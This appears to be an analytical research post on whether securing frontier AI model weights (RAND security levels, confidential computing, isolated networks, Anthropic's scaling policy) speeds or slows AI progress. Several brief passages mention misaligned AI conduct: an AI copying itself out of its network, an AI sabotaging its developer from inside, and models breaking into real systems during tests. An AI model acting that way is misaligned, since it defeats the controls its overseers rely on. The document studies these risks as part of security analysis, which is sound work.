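This protection makes models slower to respond. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the added delay at roughly 10–20%, and says that most models in commercial use run without confidential computing. If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's computing, the developer would need 10–20% more computing power for the same work. With spending that doubles every year, as in the earlier conversion, it would reach each capability about 7 to 14 weeks later, and this delay would not grow from year to year.

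That is a rough conversion of a figure for response times. A developer may be able to make up for some of the delay by handling more requests at once. The slowdown could be larger or smaller for training than for serving, since training chips exchange data constantly and SL5 would require encrypting that traffic too.

Current chips also protect weights incompletely. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory, and encrypting that memory would slow every calculation prohibitively. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the separate central processor, and that commercial designs are not intended to defend against physical attacks. elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing, while Anthropic trains and runs models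 on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A requirement to use only well-protected chips could therefore slow a developer more than the overhead does, by reducing the number of chips it can use.

CloakLM is a software defence meant to complement confidential computing. It scatters the weights across the chip's memory and shuffles their order, so a raw copy of the memory doesn't reveal how the pieces fit together. It also limits traffic between the chip and the host computer. Jain and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models ran at nearly their normal speed with CloakLM. It aims to make theft harder, but does not protect against somebody who controls the host's operating system. Scattering weights doesn't improve a model, so CloakLM's effect on capabilities depends on whether it makes developers more willing to rent hardware.

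### Chips that release answers but never weights

A stronger version of confidential computing would use a purpose-built device that stores encrypted weights, decrypts them only inside itself and has no function for releasing them. Banks and other organisations already use similar modules for encryption keys, but a key is tiny, and a frontier model needs many powerful chips working together. SecurityWeek's report on RAND's study gives this hardware as an example of measures that could take five years to put in place.

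Part of the delay arises because engineers have to design security features before they finalise the chip, so a developer that wants these features needs to persuade the manufacturer years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control their own memory, prove their identity, resist tampering and run only signed code. Even with these features, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data.

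One answer to that problem is to limit the chip to "fused" operations, each of which merges many small steps into one that engineers have checked for leaks. Engineers already fuse operations to make models run faster, because the chip then moves less data in and out of memory. As a side benefit, the security work could produce a few more of these operations. But the limit would stop researchers from trying an unchecked operation whenever they liked. That is acceptable for a finished model that does the same calculation millions of times, but a real handicap for people inventing new kinds of model.

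A device like this would therefore help a developer serve models more than develop them. Until it exists for frontier models, it can't have much effect on capabilities either way.

### Running valuable models on other people's hardware

The most plausible direct boost to capabilities comes from a larger market. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three ways for developers to benefit from confidential inference. Developers can run models in a cloud company's data centres without sharing the weights with that company, place models closer to users to reduce delays, and install them on a customer's premises without giving the customer the weights. A bank that insists on keeping its data in its own building could then buy a closed model.

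The same hardware can hide the customer's data from both the developer and the cloud company, so a hospital could send patient records to a model with less risk. Protecting data may bring in more customers than protecting weights, but it is separate from weight security, since a developer can do either without the other.

If the new customers increase a developer's revenue and research spending by 10% each, and that spending was already doubling every year, the developer would reach each level of spending about seven weeks sooner. That would roughly offset the lower end of the delay from a 10–20% computing overhead. The 10% increase is invented, but the example suggests that this spillover could matter as much as the effects of theft on research incentives.

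The contribution to capabilities may be smaller than this. Frontier developers already sell models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly without confidential computing, so the extra revenue would come only from customers and places that current arrangements exclude. These cloud companies also built confidential computing for many kinds of sensitive data, not only AI weights. If they would have extended it to AI chips anyway, work on weight security only made that happen sooner.

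The market also grows most on customers' own premises, where protection is weakest. These customers have unlimited physical access to the machine, and commercial confidential computing does not claim to withstand physical attack. SL5 would instead restrict sales, because Thiergart and colleagues would allow no connection between the secure network and outside networks, which rules out selling a protected model over the internet in the usual way. A developer might run last year's model on customers' premises and keep its best model in a sealed building. Its security work would then increase revenue from the older model and reduce revenue from the newer one.

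### Checking the software

The code that trains and runs a model includes many packages from outside the company, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Supply-chain control means listing these packages, removing unnecessary ones, checking the rest and letting machines run only code with an approved digital signature. It also means building the program in a way others can repeat, so they can confirm the finished program matches the code they inspected.

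Much of this is good engineering anyway. Fewer packages mean fewer unexpected failures, and a simpler training system might also be faster. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo notes that leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Nevo wants the US government to fund tools that rewrite insecure software and mathematically verify the result. Such tools would help nearly everyone who writes software, so AI research would be only one of many beneficiaries.

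The drawbacks appear sooner than the benefits. A researcher may have to wait for approval to use a package that takes a minute to install. If the company writes its own replacement, that code may contain flaws that the many users of a popular package would already have found.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the loss of research speed by dividing the secure network in two. Sealed "weight enclaves" hold the weights. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. In the rest of the network, researchers and AI models can run untested experiments in confined environments. This arrangement suits research that needs only a model's answers. It is much worse for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, because that work needs direct access to the weights and often involves trying one small piece of code after another.

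The draft also requires developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks before it enters the secure network. The screening is mainly a defence against sabotage, but it slows the intake of training data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no screening method yet works against sophisticated attackers.

### Vetting the staff

Under the draft standard, every position has one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

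Vetting staff produces no technology that could speed up AI, and it slows hiring and shrinks the pool of candidates, particularly in companies where many researchers are foreign citizens. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the AI industry and wants a new system that could clear people from other countries. Private checks are weaker than government clearances, though, and the draft leaves open whether a company can reach SL5 without government help.

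Staff at the highest level would also accept restrictions on their next job. These could discourage them, much as the inevitable disclosure doctrine seems to have discouraged inventors. The effect could be smaller if the restrictions covered only the few people who look after the weights.

### Isolated networks

An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. In the SL5 design it may link several sites, but each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The rooms block radio signals, have no wireless equipment and normally have no windows.

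Isolation also helps contain an AI that tries to copy itself elsewhere, which may become a stronger reason for isolation than preventing theft. But it cuts researchers off from online tools and slows the transfer of data and software from outside. A frontier developer can partly offset this by running its own AI assistants inside the isolated network.

The rule that each weight enclave must fit in a single facility may slow research the most. Sites that train one model together have to exchange updates, which can be as large as the model. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a single exchange of 1 terabyte would take 100 days, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates constantly. Anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries as a speculative way to continue one form of training, but accept that the rule may make training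 across several sites infeasible.

This rule would halve the computing power a developer could use to train its largest model if it could otherwise train across two equal sites. If the computing power used for the largest models doubles every year, halving it means a year's delay. A year is close to the worst case, because the second site could still run experiments or serve customers, and a company that expected the rule could build one bigger site. The rule causes no delay if the largest training run already fits at one site. Thiergart and colleagues list the rule as an open question and invite ideas for relaxing it.

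### What SL5 would cost in money and years

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars. The proposal does not separate the cost of security from the cost of buildings and chips that an AI developer would have needed anyway, so the extra cost could be far smaller. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also securely house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training.

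Estimates of how long SL5 would take measure different things. Nevo describes a national effort lasting two to three years. RAND thinks some measures could take five years. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to prepare for years so that it can switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. Dean forecasts that a top-priority government effort would take about a year to get from SL3 to SL5.

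Security specialists seem doubtful that money alone would much shorten the time this takes. Dean reports that in a poll at a November 2024 workshop, only 6 of 27 respondents thought a government effort with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months, and 15 disagreed. Seventeen also agreed that no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

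Nevo argues that building the tools for SL5 does not itself slow AI, because nobody has to use them until the need arises. That is mostly true of a pilot site or a chip design, but less so when the work takes scarce engineers who could have been building faster training systems. Nevo also expects a company that invests heavily in security to fall behind competitors that don't, which assumes that using the tools does slow a company down.

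### How much would research slow down?

These plans contain no direct estimate of how much securing model weights slows research. The draft SL5 standard gives no figure for lost productivity. The slowdown figures in Dean's forecast are guesses about sabotage in an imagined conflict. In that scenario, American cyberattacks slow China's leading AI project by 40% by December 2027, and Chinese attacks slow the American one by 5%.

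A project that runs 40% slower for a year loses nearly five months, and one that runs 5% slower loses less than three weeks. Estimates of how much security slows research can miss a benefit, however. Many measures that protect weights also keep saboteurs out, so they could leave a developer faster than it would have been without them. A developer that nobody tries to sabotage is slowed by the measures without getting this benefit.

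The best evidence on lost productivity comes from RAND's later work on protecting research methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define five security levels for methods, parallel to those for weights. They judge that the first two levels impose little burden, that noticeable constraints begin at the third, and that the top two would reshape how an organisation works. Measures at the fifth level could include on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on working in more than one top-secrecy research area. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but those in favour generally did not dispute that they would be expensive.

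Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because it restricts much more of researchers' daily work. The largest productivity losses that people associate with "security" may therefore come from dividing researchers into groups that can't share ideas. A developer that protected only its weights could avoid much of that loss.

How much security slows research depends heavily on how long researchers wait for approval. Suppose an experiment takes five working days, one in five experiments needs new code in a weight enclave, and each approval takes two days. The average experiment takes 5.4 days, so research runs about 7% slower and loses roughly four weeks a year. If automated checks cut the approval to an hour, the loss almost disappears. Research would run at half its former speed if every experiment needed an approval that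 took five days.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the same rule could slow research by a larger percentage as AI takes over more of the work. If AI agents cut an experiment from five days to one while the approval process stays the same, approvals raise the average time per experiment from 1 day to 1.4, and research runs 29% slower than it would without them. A developer would then be under strong pressure to automate the approvals or drop them.

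These research delays put a developer further behind every year, unlike the overhead of confidential computing, which sets it back once. After three years at 7% below its normal pace, a developer would be about 11 weeks behind.

Securing weights may slow safety research more than capabilities research. Many safety researchers need wide access to the newest model to test whether it misbehaves or to study its internal workings. Researchers who improve training methods can often experiment on smaller models that need less protection. Strong weight security could therefore slow AI progress and still leave safety research further behind capabilities research.

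### Direct effects of each component

The ratings in the table cover each component's direct effect on the capabilities of the developer that installs it. They exclude incentives to race, permission to scale and the effect on thieves.

| Component | Direct effect | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage and access control | Negligible | Most staff can work through an interface, though cutting access to a few dozen people would slow research |
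| Cap on outgoing data | Negative | Text fits under the cap, but updates for training across several sites don't; little spillover to compression |
| Confidential computing in the developer's own data centres | Negative | A delay of roughly 10–20% when serving models, and fewer suitable chips |
| Confidential computing on other people's hardware | Positive | More customers and places to run models, though much of this market exists without it |
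| Purpose-built hardware that never releases weights | Negligible | Not yet available for frontier models; better suited to serving finished models than to research |
| Software supply-chain control | Negative | Waits for approval and no interactive coding near the weights; a simpler system may win back some of the time |
| Staff vetting | Negative | Slower hiring from a smaller pool, with no reusable technology |
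| Isolated networks | Negative | No online sales of the protected model, slower transfers and less access to outside tools |

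## Whether security has led developers to scale further

Apart from its engineering effects, weight security could speed AI up by letting developers build models they would otherwise have held back, which is the term $P$ in the sum of effects. Critics make two versions of this argument. The permission claim is that a company's own policy or a government forbids further scaling until security reaches some level, so reaching that level lifts the ban. The risk compensation claim is that, where no rule forbids scaling, a developer that feels protected takes risks it would otherwise have declined.

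The permission claim depends on timing. Suppose a model will be ready at time $t_m$, the security that a rule demands will be ready at time $t_s$, and the company will obey the rule with probability $b$. The rule then delays the model on average by

$$D = b \times \max(0,\ t_s - t_m)$$

Security work can speed up AI through this route only by reducing $D$. If the security would be ready a year after the model and the company is certain to wait for it, finishing it on time saves 52 weeks. If there is only a 10% chance the company would have waited, finishing it on time saves about 5 weeks on average. If the security would be ready before the model anyway, finishing it even earlier saves nothing.

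The result also depends on the comparison. Under the same rule, a developer moves faster with better security than it would with worse security. But compared with having no rule, the rule and the security together can only slow that developer down, unless the rule also persuaded a government not to impose a stricter one.

The best evidence for the permission claim would be a model that a company held back for lack of security and then trained or released once the security was ready. The claim would be weaker if companies went ahead without the required security or changed the requirement when it got in the way.

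The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset most of the benefit. Later evidence has been less favourable to this idea, known as risk compensation. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign of it in a 2003 study of seat belt laws. An AI developer might respond to better security by taking more risk elsewhere. If it accepts a 2% chance of disaster from each model, half of it from theft, then nearly eliminating theft would let it accept almost twice as much risk from everything else.

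Confirming risk compensation would require records of managers citing security as a reason to accept some other danger, or evidence that developers whose security improved then took more risks than similar developers whose security did not. A press release that lists security among a model's safeguards is weak evidence, because a company would list it whatever its reasons for going ahead.

### The rule that Anthropic wrote

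Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the main test of the permission claim. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic defined scaling as making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms, so on paper the rule could have stopped most of its capabilities research.

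The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. These are separate from RAND's similarly numbered security levels. By May 2025, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-2 security meant stopping most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 meant strong protection against thieves who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 meant protection against states. A model that reached a given capability threshold needed the matching level.

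The table compares that version with version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic reworded the thresholds between the two, so the rows match only approximately.

| What a model can do | Security required in May 2025 | Anthropic's own commitment from February 2026 | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
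| Help expert teams develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-4, provisionally | ASL-3 or better, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, but no required level | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

The rule to stop always had exceptions. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk by other means until they were. There was also an escape clause for competition. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards an imminent catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent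 protection.

### The security standard in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It activated ASL-3 for the model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's weapons-related risks were low.

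Anthropic explains the exclusion in the changelog of the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worried mainly that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which a widely shared way around the safeguards could cause more easily than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For AI research, the danger at that level came mostly from an AI sabotaging the company from inside, which involves no theft.

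This reasoning may well be right about the average risk. It is less convincing about the worst case, because a single dishonest employee could give the weights to someone who publishes them, and many people would then have a model without safeguards.

The timing suggests that Anthropic moved the standard closer to the security it already had. Some of its staff had understood ASL-3 to mean that even technically skilled employees with authorised access could not steal the weights. People who worked on the policy later judged that goal unrealistic in the time available. If Anthropic had kept to that goal, $t_s$ would have been later than $t_m$ and Claude Opus 4 would have had to wait. The change in wording may therefore be part of why the policy allowed the release.

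Security improved under the rule. The prospect of needing ASL-3 led Anthropic to build up its security capacity and put a lot of work into capping outgoing data. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 on its policy page, including approval by several people for access to weights, research tools that work without direct access, and decoy weights to expose intruders. The planned model seems to have prompted the security work, which is the reverse of what the permission claim needs. Some of this work may have gone further than the rule required. Staff who later reviewed it thought the company would probably have met the narrower standard even without the data caps.

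Anthropic's public history of the policy also mentions lapses as small as a set of evaluations finished three days late, but it mentions no training run or release delayed for security. A short delay could have gone unreported, but a long one would have been good publicity for a company that wanted to show its rule was binding.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed language implying that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic justified this as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put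 security at roughly SL4 in the second group.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. Williams and Freund report that he defended it in a long post. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation soon, and he considers RAND's highest security level currently impossible.

The case made inside Anthropic rested on its leaders' forecast that there was a reasonable chance a model would cross the thresholds associated with state-proof security within about two years. The people behind the rewrite saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, the company might have had to restrict its models to very limited settings.

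They thought that pausing alone would be a mistake, because some competitors were not far behind and would have welcomed the opportunity. They also did not expect a pause to alarm the public, because a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can prove that the model is dangerous. This had already happened to Anthropic, which still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated ASL-3, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

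They also thought the rule was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause, so staff felt a lot of pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that strong enough safeguards were on the way. The people who describe this pressure don't think it led to unreasonable decisions. But in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed even a lower threshold, being able to do the work of a junior researcher, without more subjective judgement than it would like.

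This account weakens the permission claim. A developer whose security falls short of a rule can improve its security, decide that its model doesn't trigger the rule, or rewrite the rule. Anthropic expected not to have state-proof security in time, and it rewrote the rule. It then carried on scaling, as it presumably would have done under the old rule if it had had state-proof security. Better security would have made little difference to the pace of scaling, but a large difference to the risk of theft.

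The account comes from people defending their own decision. They also treated the two years as fixed, although time was short partly because serious work on state-proof security began so late. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to start preparing for SL5 years in advance for this reason. If Anthropic had started in 2023 and treated its higher thresholds as deadlines, the gap between $t_s$ and $t_m$ might have been short enough to wait out.

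The same people suspect that the focus on weights and data caps came at the expense of many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. They also report that staff never worked towards ASL-4 as urgently as they had towards ASL-3, because the goal was so far out of reach that they could only gamble on ambitious projects or improve security bit by bit. A security requirement that developers can't meet might therefore improve security less than one that is difficult but achievable.

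### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without the required safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. Anthropic will not get the same reaction by reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying deployment anyway. They also object that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, and that other companies may now weaken their own commitments without adding the new transparency measures. They add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

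They became more positive after studying the changes. Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They think the company had three options. It could have kept the commitment, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly, which they prefer to leaving in place a promise it would not honour.

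Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. The people responsible for the rewrite go further and doubt that such a policy would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own. If they're right, ending the commitment changed Anthropic's stated policy more than what it would have done, because $b$ was already close to zero. Better security could therefore have produced little acceleration by satisfying the rule, even while the commitment was in place.

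The old rule may still have helped get security built, because its threat of a pause gave managers a reason to put security ahead of other work. Version 3.0 replaces that threat with public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Supporters expect embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate people nearly as well. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects to research unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, though launching them does not show that they will work.

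### When Anthropic would still wait

The July 2026 version describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace the company's researchers at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. It would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

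Weight security would have opposite effects in these two situations. If Anthropic has a lead, a theft could destroy it and release the company from its commitment to wait, so preventing the theft would keep the commitment in force. This is close to what defenders hope for when they say that lead time allows caution. But if competitors are well protected, poor security could hold Anthropic back, and improving it would let the company continue. The claim that better security permits further scaling therefore still applies to a future in which the whole industry has become much more careful.

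Neither situation looks close. Anthropic would find it hard to show that nobody else will soon have a similar model, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. It has also said it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Under the policy, the necessary level of security also depends on politics. Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the industry. If China and the United States both joined such a regime, for example, an American developer would no longer need to keep out Chinese intelligence to satisfy the recommendation. An agreement could therefore replace some security engineering that would otherwise take years.

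### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of Critical models until it had specified security controls for them. As written, this ties scaling to security more tightly than Anthropic's current policy does. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

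The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels directly and recommend SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But Google DeepMind presents such measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that some protections benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

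That argument is strong when applied to security against theft. If three developers have equally dangerous models and only one of them can keep a state out, the state will steal from one of the other two. Suppose the state has an 80% chance of stealing from each poorly protected developer and a 20% chance of stealing from each well-protected one, and that the attempts are independent. If all three are poorly protected, it has about a 99% chance of getting at least one model. That chance falls only to about 97% if one developer improves its security, but to about 49% if all three do.

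All three policies therefore let the company continue if its competitors are less careful, so none makes security a strict condition for continuing. This exemption also makes $b$ smallest in a close race, when an enforced rule would slow the frontier the most.

A company may slow a model's release when the model nears a high threshold. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI has since released Astra. The slowdown appears to have delayed deployment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI slowed the research leading to its next model.

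### How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below RAND's SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives further details. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither fully met SL3 and that their security was well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should make them do it.

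Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. An outside reviewer could miss defences that an insider would know about, so the exact grade is uncertain. The broader conclusion is better supported, because Anthropic had reached a similar one itself. According to Faisal, the company judged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard, and that it is investing heavily to meet it.

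Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that some of Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover every employee or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. The company's report also covers a security incident in which nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

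Developers are still trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Even so, Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. If that estimate and the recent reviews are both roughly right, the two leading companies rose by less than one security level in 19 months, while their models became far more capable.

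A company just below SL3 may still meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, because RAND's SL3 covers disloyal employees, whereas ASL-3 has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. The *Financial Times* report therefore does not show that Anthropic broke its own rule, but it does show that a developer can comply with its own policy and still be exposed to thieves it should be able to stop under an independent scale.

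### Scaling without the security

Developers kept scaling without the highest levels of security, so those levels could not have caused that scaling. This is a good argument against the strongest form of the permission claim, that developers can't scale further until they can keep states out, but it doesn't show that security has had nothing to do with scaling.

The argument applies less clearly to moderate security. Anthropic had ASL-3 security in place when it released its later models, and its 2025 policy required no more than that for most of them. Without it, the company might have delayed Claude Opus 4 or faced more criticism for releasing it. It might also have relied on the interim measures that the policy allowed. Moderate security is much quicker to build than state-proof security, so any delay it avoided was probably weeks or months. This is a guess, because no one, including Anthropic,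 has published how long the release would have been delayed.

The events also do not show what developers would do with much better security. A company that could credibly claim SL4 might win government contracts, gain access to more data centres or find it easier to resist calls for a pause. These effects are plausible, but nobody has observed them because no frontier developer has reached SL4.

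The evidence is mostly against risk compensation, the idea that developers scale further because security makes them feel safe. If a company openly calls its security inadequate and carries on scaling, feeling safe from theft is not its reason. In its assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that it was critical for alignment and security to "mature faster than capabilities advance". It gave this as one reason to support coordinated and verifiable pacing across the industry. Pressure from competitors explains Anthropic's behaviour better than complacency about weight theft does.

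A company's public statements may not reflect how its managers feel, though, and a moderate improvement in security could have reassured them somewhat. Testing this would require comparing developers whose security improved at different times. Such a comparison would have very little statistical power, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all react to one another.

In the clearest case of a safeguard allowing a release, the safeguard was against misuse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. It later offered the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters that block dangerous requests, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. The filters seem to have allowed the release in the way that weight security would under the permission claim, since the model was ready before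 the filters were and the company released it once they were in place. If weight security had been the obstacle, filters would not have removed it, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

Even this delay affected sales more than research. In the risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, and described it as noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks. Axios reports that the company used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, AI agent work and data generation, and had no plans to release Model 2. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests several possible reasons for keeping it in-house, including that it might be specialised for internal work or that its release might help competitors move faster.

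A rule that restricts only release therefore does little to slow a developer's own research, and it may encourage the developer to keep its best models for internal use. Those models need as much protection as the released ones, since a thief who wants to speed up AI research would probably prefer them.

### Security as a condition for chips and data centres abroad

The best support for the permission claim may come from governments, because a company can change its own policy but needs a government to grant it an export licence. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from China. A foreign government or cloud company that wants many of these chips has to persuade American officials that nobody will divert them and that Chinese firms won't use them remotely. If the data centre will host a frontier model, officials also have to trust the buyer with the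 model's weights.

The United Arab Emirates is the best-known case. In 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company that had faced American criticism over its Chinese links. The investment came with a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft has since said that it received licences to send advanced chips to the country partly because of its work to meet the licences' cybersecurity and national security conditions.

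In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to generalise this approach. Its rule on AI diffusion would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights and made it easier for companies that met security standards to build large data centres abroad. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and in the same week it announced plans with the UAE for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

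These deals link security to expansion, but they don't clearly show that security caused it. Both governments had other reasons to agree, including investment, diplomatic influence and the wish to stop Chinese companies from becoming the suppliers instead. The assurances also concern the location and use of chips at least as much as the theft of weights. A data centre could control very well who rents its chips and still be unable to stop a state from copying a model's weights.

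Whether the deals speed up frontier AI development depends on what limits it. If developers are short of chips, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for American data centres, and total computing power stays the same. If they are short of electricity or building permits, data centres in the Gulf can give them computing power they would not otherwise have.

Suppose a developer has 4 gigawatts of computing capacity, doubles it every year and gains another gigawatt through a deal in the Gulf. It then reaches each level of capacity about 17 weeks sooner. Security assurances account for all 17 weeks if the deal would have been impossible without them, or a little over 3 weeks on average if they raised the chance of the deal by 20 percentage points. The capacity would also have to be suitable for training or research, because a site that only serves local customers would advance frontier AI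 mainly through extra revenue.

The figures are invented, but the calculation shows which records would answer the question. The most useful would be records of applications that American officials refused because of poor security, then approved after the applicant improved it, with nothing else about the deal changing. But licence decisions are mostly confidential, and the Gulf agreements also involved investment pledges and diplomacy, which makes the effect of security hard to isolate. Microsoft's account of its own licences is some evidence of a permission effect, but the company has an interest in showing that its security work was worthwhile.

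## How much weight security slows the spread of dangerous capabilities

Weight security is meant to slow down people other than the developer, and the sum $E$ leaves them out. A thief who copies a model can run it without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. The thief can also build on the model, for example by training it further on hacking or by distilling it into a smaller model that costs less to run.

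The value of preventing this depends on how often thieves would succeed, and on how soon they would get an equally capable model anyway.

### The theft record

As of December 2025, no outsider was publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's secret weights. In the two leaks RAND counted, someone with permission to hold the weights passed them on. Meta's model leaked after the company gave it to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of one of its customers.

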